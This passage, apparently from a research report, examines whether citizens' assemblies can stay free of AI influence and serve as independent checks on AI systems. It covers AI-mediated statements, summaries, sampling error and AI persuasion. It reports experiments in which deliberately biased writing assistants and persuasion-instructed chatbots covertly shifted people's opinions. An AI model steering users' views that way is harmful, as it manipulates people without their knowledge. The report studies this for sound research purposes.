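Organisers can have two separate reasons to keep AI out of a deliberation. They may believe that people deliberate better without it, or they may want a result that is independent of the AI systems they plan to test. These reasons can lead to different decisions about which tools to allow. Software that cuts off every speaker after 45 seconds may make a conversation about nuclear power worse without giving anyone an opinion on the subject. A language model that explains the subject clearly may improve the conversation, but the result can no longer serve as an outside check on how language models affect opinion.

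### Where AI can enter

| Stage | What AI might do | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Write invitations, pick a balanced group from the volunteers | Who takes part |
| Briefing papers | Draft or simplify the arguments | Which arguments members see, and how convincing they sound |
| Expert testimony | Help experts prepare, merge members' questions | What members ask and hear |
| Translation | Translate speech and documents | The tone or strength of a claim |
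| Facilitation | Run the speaking queue, prompt quiet members | Who speaks, and sometimes about what |
| Note-taking | Transcribe the discussion | Which remarks survive |
| Summaries | Condense what members said | Whether rare views survive |
| Drafting | Write recommendations | The wording that members vote on |
| Between sessions | Answer members' questions at home | Arguments that the rest of the group never hears or challenges |

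Some of these uses are easy to miss. A member who looks up a fact at home may find an AI-written answer above the search results, and an expert may have prepared her slides with a chatbot. "AI" is also a vague word for a rule, since it can cover both a chatbot and a spell-checker. A rule that names the tasks people must do themselves will be easier to enforce.

### Four grades of "AI-free"

A scale is more useful than a yes-or-no label. In this one, each grade keeps the rules of the grades before it.

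| Grade | Rule | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI-written result | People write and edit all recommendations and consensus texts | Keep every draft with its author's name, and let members compare the final text with their own notes |
| 2. No AI-supplied content | AI does not write, select or summarise any information or argument that members receive. It may transcribe, translate and keep time | Authors and experts sign declarations, organisers publish a list of all software, and bilingual people check a sample of the translations |
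| 3. No AI in the sessions | People do all the interpreting, facilitating and note-taking, and members cannot consult AI | Members hand in their phones, and an independent observer inspects the equipment |
| 4. No AI at any stage | Nobody uses AI for recruitment or preparation, and members do not consult it about the subject between the invitation and the final vote | Organisers keep recruitment records, members sign an undertaking and answer anonymous questions afterwards, and a residential meeting removes the time at home |

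A deliberative poll meets grade 1 automatically, because it ends with private questionnaires and has no joint text for AI to write. A poll used to test chatbots must meet at least grade 2. Using a different company's model for the briefing papers would not make the poll independent, since Hewitt and colleagues found hardly any difference in how six companies' models affected opinion.

Nobody can fully verify grade 4, because members can deny using AI, as suspected users did in Xu and Malkin's survey. Organisers should report both the rule they set and the grade they checked. The Snohomish County assembly, for example, may have met grade 3 in practice, but its organisers mention neither a rule nor a check. Even grade 4 covers only the period after the invitation, so it doesn't account for what members had already absorbed from AI.

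### Were Stanford's online polls AI-free?

Three of the four polls behind DeliberationBench used automated moderation. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe the Stanford platform they helped to build and list the 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants it had hosted by December 2025. The list includes the climate poll, the Meta forum on chatbots and the poll on democratic reform, which supply most of the benchmark's 65 proposals. Only the original America in One Room, held in Dallas, had human moderators. Gelauff and colleagues date the democratic reform poll to June 2023, but Hewitt and colleagues give 2022. If the later date is right, the poll took place after ChatGPT's release.

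The platform moderates mostly by fixed rules about turns and time. It also transcribes speech as people talk and scores the transcript for abusive language, which it reports to human supervisors. In May 2022 its developers added prompts that quote whichever argument on the agenda the group has discussed least. People write and vet those arguments in advance, but software chooses which one to show.

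The climate poll took place in September 2021, before that change, so its moderation fits grade 2. The other two polls came later and may have used the new prompts, which would break a strict reading of grade 2. The breach would be minor, because a prompt that favours neglected arguments works against a one-sided discussion. There are more serious doubts about newer polls, because a feature from April 2025 lets organisers use AI to combine the groups' questions into new ones for the expert panel.

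Gelauff and colleagues also disclose that, from February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept the platform's prompts for quiet participants from appearing, though the logs recorded them as shown. Anyone checking such rules therefore needs to watch a participant's screen as well as read the logs.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment in AI-run deliberation gave AI the job that even grade 1 reserves for people. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to write statements that a divided group could endorse, and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. A round took about 15 minutes:

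1. About five people each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winners from the predicted rankings.
4. The group ranked the winning drafts, and each member privately criticised the one that came top.
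5. The system wrote revised statements, the group ranked those, and members chose between the best original and the best revision.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The machine therefore wrote somewhat more acceptable statements than briefly trained amateurs did. But the comparison left out the round of criticism, and it provides little evidence about how the whole procedure would compare with a well-run assembly, where members talk to each other.

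Members of groups that used the machine also moved closer together in their views. In the first of three large samples, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not increase in separate groups where people only read and rated each other's opinions. But Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Having a mediator seems to matter more than whether the mediator is an AI system.

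The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority position. An analysis of the wording gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, after the critics had replied. People's own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Finally, the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who reflected the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, without expert witnesses. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent.

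Using these figures as an outside reference would require knowing whether the participants or the machine caused the shifts. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side also moved further in that direction, and found no clear link (p = 0.15). The check compares groups, so it could easily miss a slant shared by all the statements. A parallel assembly with human-written statements would be a better test.

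### Human and automated moderators compared

A Finnish trial from 2023 better isolates the moderator's effect. Gelauff and colleagues report that researchers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. The two online settings are the most useful to compare because both groups met by video and differed mainly in who or what ran the discussion.

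A later audio-only trial in Nepal mostly confirmed the Finnish findings. But it took place in May 2025, when the platform's prompts were not reaching anyone, so it cannot show whether the prompts affect opinion.

These trials suggest that organisers can let software manage the speaking queue without much effect on the outcome. They do not cover AI that supplies arguments or questions a member's reasoning. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment suited to testing such AI. Before a group discussion, some participants reflect in a dialogue with AI, some follow written instructions for reflection, and some do neither. If the AI group then had better discussions than the group with written instructions, the difference would be due to AI, since both groups had reflected. But a large improvement would also mean that AI had influenced the discussion,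 which would make the discussion's outcome less useful as a test of AI.

Fulay and Roy (2025) went further in *The Empty Chair*, using an AI tool that listened to a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and contributed the views of absent stakeholders. Participants said it raised perspectives they had not considered, though some of its contributions were too general. They also worried about relying on AI to understand other people. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a facilitator with a list of affected groups would have done as well.

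### What AI summaries leave out

Summarizing is among the most tempting uses of AI in a deliberation, because people take a long time to read hundreds of contributions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models do it. 1,000 Americans wrote opinions on two of the questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and said whether they thought most of the country disagreed with them. The researchers scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

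Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on the AI question. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual reasoning, such as the argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Random splits of the opinions produced gaps of at most 0.002, so group size does not explain the difference.

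The scores came from another AI model, which the researchers had trained on human ratings. Its scores correlated moderately with people's, at about 0.48. It may tend to give low scores to hesitant or unusual opinions whatever the summary contains. The study had no human-written summaries, so it doesn't show that people would leave out less than AI does.

The Habermas Machine gave minorities more weight after they criticised its first draft. The two studies define a minority differently, but together they suggest that people should review any summary that describes them before anyone relies on it, whoever wrote it. At grade 2, human note-takers would write the summary and members would have time to object.

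### Who would join?

AI can also change the result of a deliberation by discouraging people from taking part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as checking facts or summarising arguments. Three of the tasks, chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the other three as done by people. Respondents were less interested in taking part when AI did the work, and expected the deliberation to be lower quality.

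The effect was weaker among people who saw more benefits in AI and stronger among those who saw more risks. An AI-run assembly on how chatbots should behave would therefore tend to lose the people who worry most about chatbots, and balancing the group by age, sex and education would not correct for this. However, the survey measured interest in a hypothetical event, and people offered payment to attend a real one may care less about whether an AI takes the notes.

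An invitation that advertises an "AI-free" assembly could attract people who dislike AI. Organisers could leave the label off the invitation and explain the rules once people have expressed interest. They could also ask volunteers about their attitude to AI and balance the group by their answers, as they do by age.

### Scale against practice

The case for AI mediation starts from how few people get to deliberate. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) build on Fishkin's trilemma, in which mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. A vote includes everyone equally but requires no deliberation, while a deliberative poll achieves equality and deliberation for a few hundred people. They also describe a public consultation in the United States on how to allocate kidneys for transplant, which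 took 20 years and produced a widely praised formula.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that an assembly needs more facilitators and note-takers as it grows, whereas software can prompt reflection, group similar opinions and moderate for each additional person at very little extra cost. They want AI to make information easier to reach without hurrying people's thinking, since weighing others' views takes time.

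So far, the evidence for mass deliberation comes from small groups. The Habermas Machine experiments tested groups of about five, and in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* the summaries stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions. Newer models may do better. Scale also matters less for a test of AI systems than for a public decision, because a test needs a good sample, not millions of participants.

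DemocracyNext's paper *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, July 2026) objects to judging AI tools by speed. It argues that assemblies also train people in abilities that democracy needs, such as reasoning, listening and reaching a shared judgement. The paper borrows the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between complementary tools, which leave people more able after they put them away, as an abacus does for arithmetic, and competitive tools, which leave them less able. Software would be complementary if it asked a member which experience her opinion rests on, and competitive if it wrote her contribution for her.

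They sort automation by how much participants lose from it. Participants lose almost nothing when AI handles transcription, translation and scheduling. They lose some useful work when it drafts a first summary or shortens the list of questions for experts, which may be worth it if members then revise the result. Having AI facilitate or make sense of the discussion defeats the purpose of the assembly. They doubt that the Habermas Machine's procedure counts as deliberation, because its participants never meet each other.

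This is mostly an argument from principle, and Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not tested many of the tools in this way. They cite a 2026 study in which people who had ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading did worse once the help ended. Their criticism of the Stanford platform is partly unfair. They say it gives everyone the same speaking time, but it limits only the length of each turn, and people can rejoin the queue. Their question about what an automated moderator would do when someone bursts into tears is harder to answer.

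The paper's ranking also differs from the one that a test of AI would need:

| Use of AI | Cost to participants' abilities, according to DemocracyNext | Threat to independence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription for the record | Almost none | Low |
| Translation | Almost none | Moderate, because members hear some arguments only in AI's wording |
| Shortening the list of questions for experts | Some | Moderate, because AI affects what the experts answer |
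| Running the speaking queue | High, if it replaces a facilitator | Low |
| Telling the group what it concluded | High | High |

An organiser who wants a deliberation to be both good and independent has to meet the standards in both columns. The speaking queue and translation are the difficult cases because each is acceptable in one column and doubtful in the other.

### What exclusion costs

A strict rule against AI does the most harm when members need translation. Chwalisz and colleagues describe a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, that deliberated in seven languages. Each member received an AI-assisted summary in their own language at the end of the day, after a facilitator had reviewed it. The software came from Dembrane, whose chief executive is one of the paper's four authors, so the example is not neutral.

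Human interpreters could do the same work, but the assembly would need many of them. If the 40 members sat at five tables, with all seven languages at each and one used as the common language, each table would need six interpreters, for a total of 30 at a time. Seating people by language would reduce the number, but members would hear less from people unlike themselves.

Excluding people who need machine translation can distort an assembly's result more than translating for them. Suppose a fifth of a town's residents cannot follow the discussion without translation, and 70 per cent of them would support a proposal after deliberating, compared with 45 per cent of everyone else. Support across the whole town would be 50 per cent, but an assembly without these residents would report 45. If machine translation affected only these residents' opinions, it would have to lower their support by 25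 points to cause the same five-point error.

Similar problems arise for deaf members who rely on live captions and for people who find official language hard to read. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) suggests that language models could also turn a personal story into the structured argument that decision-makers expect. This could help a hesitant speaker, but the other members would then respond partly to the model's version of her story. A human helper could ask her what she wants the group to understand, or the facilitator could give her enough time to tell the story.

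A workable rule would allow captions and translation for members who need them, even at grade 3, provided organisers record each exception and a person checks a sample of the output. To measure how much the exception matters, organisers could randomly assign some tables to human interpreters and others to machine translation, using the same briefing papers and questions. If opinions shifted in the same way at both kinds of table, later assemblies on similar subjects could use the cheaper method. If opinions shifted differently, organisers could use the recordings to find which arguments had changed in translation.

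## Can a deliberation be free of AI when its members already use it?

Organisers can keep AI out of the meetings, but they can't undo its earlier influence on members. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that 19 per cent of American adults used AI at least six days a week in August 2026, up from 8 per cent in March. The effect on a deliberation depends on how much AI had already changed members' opinions and how much of that change remains after the discussion.

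### How AI reaches people before the invitation

Members' own use is the easiest route to see. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*. Use varies greatly with age, as these figures from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* show:

| Age | Used ChatGPT, 2023 | Used ChatGPT, 2026 |
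|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 19% |
| All adults | 18% | 44% |

Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, which may explain part of the rise. But other surveys also show a rise. Weekly use of generative AI went from 18 to 34 per cent in a year across six countries, including Argentina, France and Japan, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

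Fewer people ask chatbots about current affairs. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10 per cent worldwide and 16 per cent among people under 35. But a person can also pick up a view about privacy or family duty while asking a chatbot for advice about her mother. People also encounter AI without choosing to. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77 per cent of American adults see AI search summaries at least sometimes.

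AI can also influence members through other people's writing. A colleague's email or a neighbour's post may contain phrases and arguments that a chatbot supplied, and the reader usually can't tell. Expert witnesses can also pass on AI's influence. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, point out that academics often speak from scripts, which AI may have written. An expert can truthfully declare that she wrote her own slides and still repeat a framing of the issue that she first met in a chatbot's answer.

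Anderson and colleagues looked for traces of AI in unscripted speech. They collected 22 million words from 1,326 episodes of conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. Twenty words that AI is known to overuse became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms showed no clear trend. Among the twenty, "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, "delve" did not rise significantly, and "realm" fell.

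This fits the idea that people absorb AI's habits without copying its text, but the study can't show that AI was the cause. Some of the words were already on the rise before ChatGPT, and "align" may have spread because podcast guests talk about aligning AI. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers would need to follow individual speakers for a long time and record how much AI-written language each one encountered. A change in vocabulary also doesn't show a change in opinion.

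### How far AI can move an opinion

Experiments that randomly assign who uses AI give better evidence of its effects. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published two such experiments, involving 2,582 people, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggested phrases as they typed and could insert one by pressing a key. The suggestions came from a model that the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A further group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

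On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30 per cent of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their attitudes shifted too.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's attitudes to the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks before the writing task. Writing with biased AI suggestions moved people away from their earlier positions, while the control group's positions did not change. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand and telling others afterwards did not reduce the shift. About three quarters of the people who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views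 on social issues*.

The researchers biased the writing assistants on purpose, so the experiments show that a slanted assistant can shift people's opinions but don't measure how far ordinary assistants have moved the public. The experiments also measured only short-term effects. Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations for the shift, with different consequences for deliberation. If the suggestions made one side's arguments easier to recall, a session with opposing experts should help. If people inferred their opinion from what they had just written, they may arrive at an assembly ready to defend it.

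Conversation with an AI can change people's opinions more than reading text it has written. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

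These models were instructed to persuade, unlike an assistant helping with a recipe. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot unless someone paid them. But nobody in the experiment used AI on the issue every week for a year, as some assembly members may have. Organisers also can't assume that human experts will offset a chatbot's influence, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than they are in written dialogue.

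### How a small bias spreads

AI can influence people who never use it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) show how a slight bias could grow as it spreads. They first asked nine language models to improve or draft social media posts on contested subjects, and to preserve the meaning of the human text. The models still shifted the opinions in it, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies had broadly similar biases, so the biases would not necessarily cancel out in a population that uses several models.

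Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled a network in which AI edits what people post. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion and the opinions she reads. Her "stubbornness", λ, is the weight on her original opinion. The AI keeps a share m of each opinion it edits and replaces the rest with its own neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the AI's initial bias multiplied by

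(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose average support for a policy is 45 on a 100-point scale, the AI's neutral point is 70, and m is 0.8. Editing everyone's posts once would make average support appear to be 50, a bias of five points. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.6, and support eventually settles at about 53. The public then leans in favour of the policy instead of against it, though nobody asked an AI system for its view.

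Simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users had AI edit the posts of 60 per cent of them. The final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. People whose posts the AI never edited were affected too, because they read the edited posts of others. The multiplier depends heavily on how stubborn people are, and real readers may discount a post that sounds machine-polished. LinkedIn has also withdrawn the post-improvement feature that Tsirtsis and colleagues used as their leading example. The model is better evidence that AI can affect non-users than of how much it has affected them.

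### The Meta Community Forum

Researchers have compared chatbot users with non-users in a real deliberation, the October 2023 Meta forum that supplied DeliberationBench's questions about chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people from its online panels in four countries chosen by Meta. About a third were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned another 1,502 to a control group. 1,545 people deliberated, and 1,108 controls finished.

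| Country | Deliberated | Control group | Had used a chatbot before the forum | After the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 362 | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 402 | 236 | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 272 | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 393 | 238 | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Each country held its own deliberation, in its own language, over one weekend. The deliberators were compared with a control group on 36 proposals in each of four countries. Their opinions changed significantly differently from the control group's in 30 of the 144 comparisons, when about seven would be expected by chance. The most consistent change was in support for letting chatbots draw on past conversations without telling the user, which fell relative to the control group in every country, and significantly in all but Germany.

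Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users generally held similar views before the forum and moved in the same directions during it. Where they differed, non-users were usually more cautious, and the gaps generally narrowed. Brazil and the United States were exceptions. In Brazil, a significant gap opened over whether chatbots should be able to give offensive answers if users know about it, because non-users withdrew their support. In the United States, users were about 20 percentage points more favourable to humanlike chatbots before the forum, and 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Those gaps narrowed only slightly.

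This is mildly reassuring about direct use, at least as it stood in 2023. It can't rule out indirect influence, because the comparison counts non-users as unaffected by AI. If AI had shifted everyone's support for a proposal by three points, through search results and other people's writing, and shifted users' support by a further five, the comparison would show only the five-point difference. If the indirect shift were the only one, the comparison would show no difference between users and non-users.

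Users and non-users also differ in age, education and curiosity about technology, so a gap between the two groups does not isolate AI's effect. Having "used" a chatbot could also mean anything from trying one once to using one every day.

The forum may also have attracted unusually keen chatbot users. Nearly 60 per cent of its American participants had used a chatbot, while Pew found that 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT that year. The forum asked about any similar chatbot, not only ChatGPT, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. The organisers balanced the sample by age, sex and education, but it could still over-represent people interested in AI. Chang and colleagues also think the invitation itself increased chatbot use, because many people tried one out of curiosity after receiving it.

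### Why a larger sample doesn't help

A simple model shows what prior exposure does to the result. Let c be the support a proposal would have after deliberation if AI had never influenced anyone, s the shift that AI caused beforehand, and r the share of that shift that deliberation removes. Then

expected result = c + (1 − r) × s

If c is 50 per cent, AI has added five points and deliberation removes half of them, the expected result is 50 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5 per cent. The remaining 2.5 points do not depend on the number of participants. A larger sample only narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure:

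| Participants | Expected result | 95% margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5% | ±9.8 points | 42.7–62.3% |
| 1,000 | 52.5% | ±3.1 points | 49.4–55.6% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% | ±1.0 point | 51.5–53.5% |

With 10,000 participants, the range no longer includes the true 50 per cent, so the organisers would be confident in a wrong result. Organisers of a typical assembly have less reason to worry about the leftover influence, because with 100 participants it is small compared with the sampling error.

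Nobody knows the value of r. It could be close to 1 if AI had persuaded people with false claims that experts can easily correct. It could even be negative if most members of a group had absorbed the same view from AI and talked each other further into it. The before-and-after questionnaires are not enough to determine it, because a fall in support from 55 to 52.5 per cent could mean that deliberation had removed half of AI's influence, or that AI had never influenced the members and a good argument had turned some of them against the proposal.

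Researchers could estimate r by shifting opinions and measuring how much of the shift survives deliberation. They would randomly assign volunteers to talk with a chatbot that favours one side of an issue or with one that discusses travel, and then have all of them deliberate in the same way. If the first group starts eight points more favourable to that side than the second and finishes three points more favourable, deliberation has removed five eighths of the shift. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 30 on a 100-point scale, a three-point difference reaches statistical significance only with about 800 people assigned to each chatbot, and more once the researchers allow for members of a deliberating group influencing each other. The trial would measure only the effect of one recent conversation, which may be easier to undo than years of use. Researchers would need to tell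 the volunteers about the experiment afterwards, and no government should act on the volunteers' conclusions.

### Four remedies

Organisers could recruit people who don't use AI, but these people tend to be older. According to Pew, 81 per cent of Americans over 65 do not use ChatGPT, compared with 39 per cent of those under 30. Even if organisers corrected the age balance, the young non-users they found would be an increasingly unusual minority, and most would still read AI summaries when they search the web.

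The Meta forum shows how much this remedy could change a result. If 60 per cent of a sample use chatbots, and users are 20 points more favourable to humanlike chatbots than non-users, leaving out the users would lower total support by 12 points. This would remove AI influence if using chatbots caused the whole gap, but it would exclude legitimate supporters if people who like humanlike chatbots are instead more likely to use them. The organisers could not tell which from the forum's data, and the potential error is far larger than the 2.5 points in the model.

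Organisers could record members' exposure to AI without excluding anyone. They would ask how often members use AI, for what, and whether they have discussed the subject with it, and then estimate what the result would be at a lower level of use. This relies on members remembering their use accurately and admitting to it. It also corrects only for differences between members, so it would not remove the three points that AI had added to everyone's support in the earlier example.

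Knowing which AI product people used is a poor guide to what they read there. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. The explanations favoured the pro-life side on abortion, a bias they traced to a single guideline about challenging mainstream narratives. A company can change such a guideline at any time, so two people who used the same feature in different months may have been exposed to different biases. Records of exposure are still worth keeping, because a large gap between heavy and light users would be a warning.

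A third possibility is to give members the strongest case against whatever AI systems tend to favour. Before writing the briefing, researchers could put the question to the most popular models many times and list the most common arguments and factual claims. Human authors would then correct the false claims and make sure the opposing side has a good answer to the rest. The failed warnings in the Williams-Ceci experiments don't count strongly against this, since people who are warned about a bias still haven't seen the arguments they missed. But AI may favour one side because the evidence does, and a briefing that leans the other way to compensate would then make the result worse.

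The last remedy is a period without AI before the deliberation. If about 40 per cent of a chatbot's effect remains after a month, a five-point shift would shrink to two points, and a deliberation that halved the remaining shift would leave one point. At the same rate, 16 per cent of the effect would remain after two months and about 6 per cent after three. These later figures are guesses, though, because Hackenburg and colleagues followed people up only once, and the effect may fade quickly at first and then stop fading.

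Abstaining for months would be hard for people who use AI at work, and the heaviest users would be the most likely to refuse or cheat. Abstaining also wouldn't protect anyone from other people's AI-assisted writing. Members may forget accurate facts they learned from a chatbot along with misleading arguments, just as the members of America in One Room lost most of their changes of opinion within ten months. Asking a randomly chosen half of the members to abstain would be more informative than asking all of them, because a clear difference between the halves after deliberation would show that recent personal use still mattered.

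### Does it matter where an opinion came from?

None of these remedies produces participants whom AI has not influenced, so the case for AI-free deliberation can't depend on finding them. Chang and colleagues regard the opinion participants hold after hearing the counterarguments as a considered judgement, whether or not it has changed. By that standard, it doesn't matter where the opinion came from. A woman may first have heard from a chatbot that an AI assistant should tell the family about an elderly user's failing memory. If she then listens to a man whose son stole from him, thinks about it and still favours telling the family, the opinion is as much hers as if she had first read it in a newspaper.

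But her discussion tests only the assumptions that somebody thinks to question. People who are used to assistants that remember every conversation may argue about whom the assistant should tell without asking whether it should judge anyone's memory at all. The comparison with newspapers is weaker here because readers of rival papers bring different assumptions to the discussion.

Organisers can search for such gaps. Where recordings or transcripts of deliberations from before ChatGPT survive, researchers could compare the arguments in them with those people make now on the same subject. An argument that was common in 2019 and has since disappeared may be outdated, but it belongs in the briefing until someone shows that it is. Before seeing any materials, members could also write down what they think the question leaves out.

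If members can examine their views in this way, the deliberation is good enough for making a decision but not for testing AI, because any AI influence that survives the discussion will usually move the result towards what AI systems already favour. Agreement between a mini-public and an AI system may therefore partly reflect members' earlier use of AI. Disagreement is easier to trust, because that use would usually have reduced it. Suppose most chatbots favour telling the family and only 40 per cent of a mini-public agree. Unless members were reacting against AI, their earlier use of it has probably raised that figure, so the public's real disagreement with the chatbots is probably larger than the result suggests.

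## Can a few hundred people stand for a whole population?

A mini-public can fail to match the population for three reasons. The lottery may draw an unusual group. The people who accept the invitation may differ from those who refuse it. And the discussion may take a direction it would not have taken with other members. Inviting more people makes an unusual draw less likely, but it does not correct the bias caused by refusals and may do little about the course of the discussion.

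### The luck of the draw

If organisers draw people at random and everyone agrees to take part, the 95 per cent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of people who hold a view and n is the number of members. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split. For 99 members, the size of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 99), or about 10 percentage points. For the 523 participants in America in One Room it is about 4 points.

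Most mini-publics are smaller than either. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, report a median of 40 members in an OECD dataset. If 60 per cent of the public support a policy, 95 per cent of random groups of 40 will start with between 45 and 75 per cent in favour. About 7 per cent of all such groups will start with a majority against. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who proposed the idea of mini-publics in 1970, later suggested about a thousand members.

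The formula treats every member as independent, which stops being true once they talk. People in the same small group hear the same arguments and may end up with more similar views than people in different groups. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent people the sample is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the size of each group and ρ is the within-group correlation, roughly the share of variation in opinion that lies between groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so 523 people count as about 361.

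| Members | Margin if independent | Effective number in groups of ten | Margin then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 points | 28 | ±18.7 points |
| 99 | ±9.8 points | 68 | ±11.9 points |
| 523 | ±4.3 points | 361 | ±5.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 690 | ±3.7 points |

The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration. At 0.2, the 523 people would count as 187. The adjustment also assumes that people influence only members of their own group. In a citizens' assembly that meets for months, all 99 members may influence one another, which would make the whole assembly a single group. At a correlation of 0.05, the divisor would then be 1 + 98 × 0.05 = 5.9, and the 99 members would count as 17.

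Random selection represents small minorities least reliably. A random group of 100 contains, on average, one member of a minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population, and 37 per cent of such groups contain nobody from it. A minority of 10 per cent would have about ten members, but the margin of error on their views would be 31 percentage points. Combinations of traits are even harder to cover. Spada and Peixoto imagine a population divided into five equal groups each by age, income, education and region, and two by gender. This gives 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so an assembly would need at least 1,250 members to include one person from each.

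Many guides recommend that a proposal should pass only with about 80 per cent support, as in Snohomish County. This makes it unlikely that a proposal will pass just because the group happens to favour it more than the public does. If the public were evenly split, a random group of 40 would reach 80 per cent in favour about once in ten thousand draws. But a proposal with 65 per cent support among the public would almost always fail, and it would be wrong to read that failure as public opposition. A high threshold suits a body whose approval leads to action, but a body that is supposed to measure opinion also needs to avoid making majority support look like opposition.

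### Who accepts the invitation

For its 2004 assembly on electoral reform, British Columbia sent letters to 23,034 randomly chosen residents. Of these, 1,715 (7.4 per cent) volunteered, and the organisers drew 158 members from the volunteers. That is a good response by recent standards. In the OECD dataset, Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4 per cent across 343 cases, and nine in ten cases were below 11 per cent.

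Organisers count acceptance in different ways, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Recruiters for a 2017 British assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people. Of these, 2,742 were interested in principle but only 1,155 agreed to enter the draw, so the organisers could have reported an acceptance rate of either 55 or 23 per cent.

A low rate does not by itself make a group unrepresentative. The error in a result depends on how far the people who accept differ from those who refuse:

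error = (1 − acceptance rate) × (support among accepters − support among refusers)

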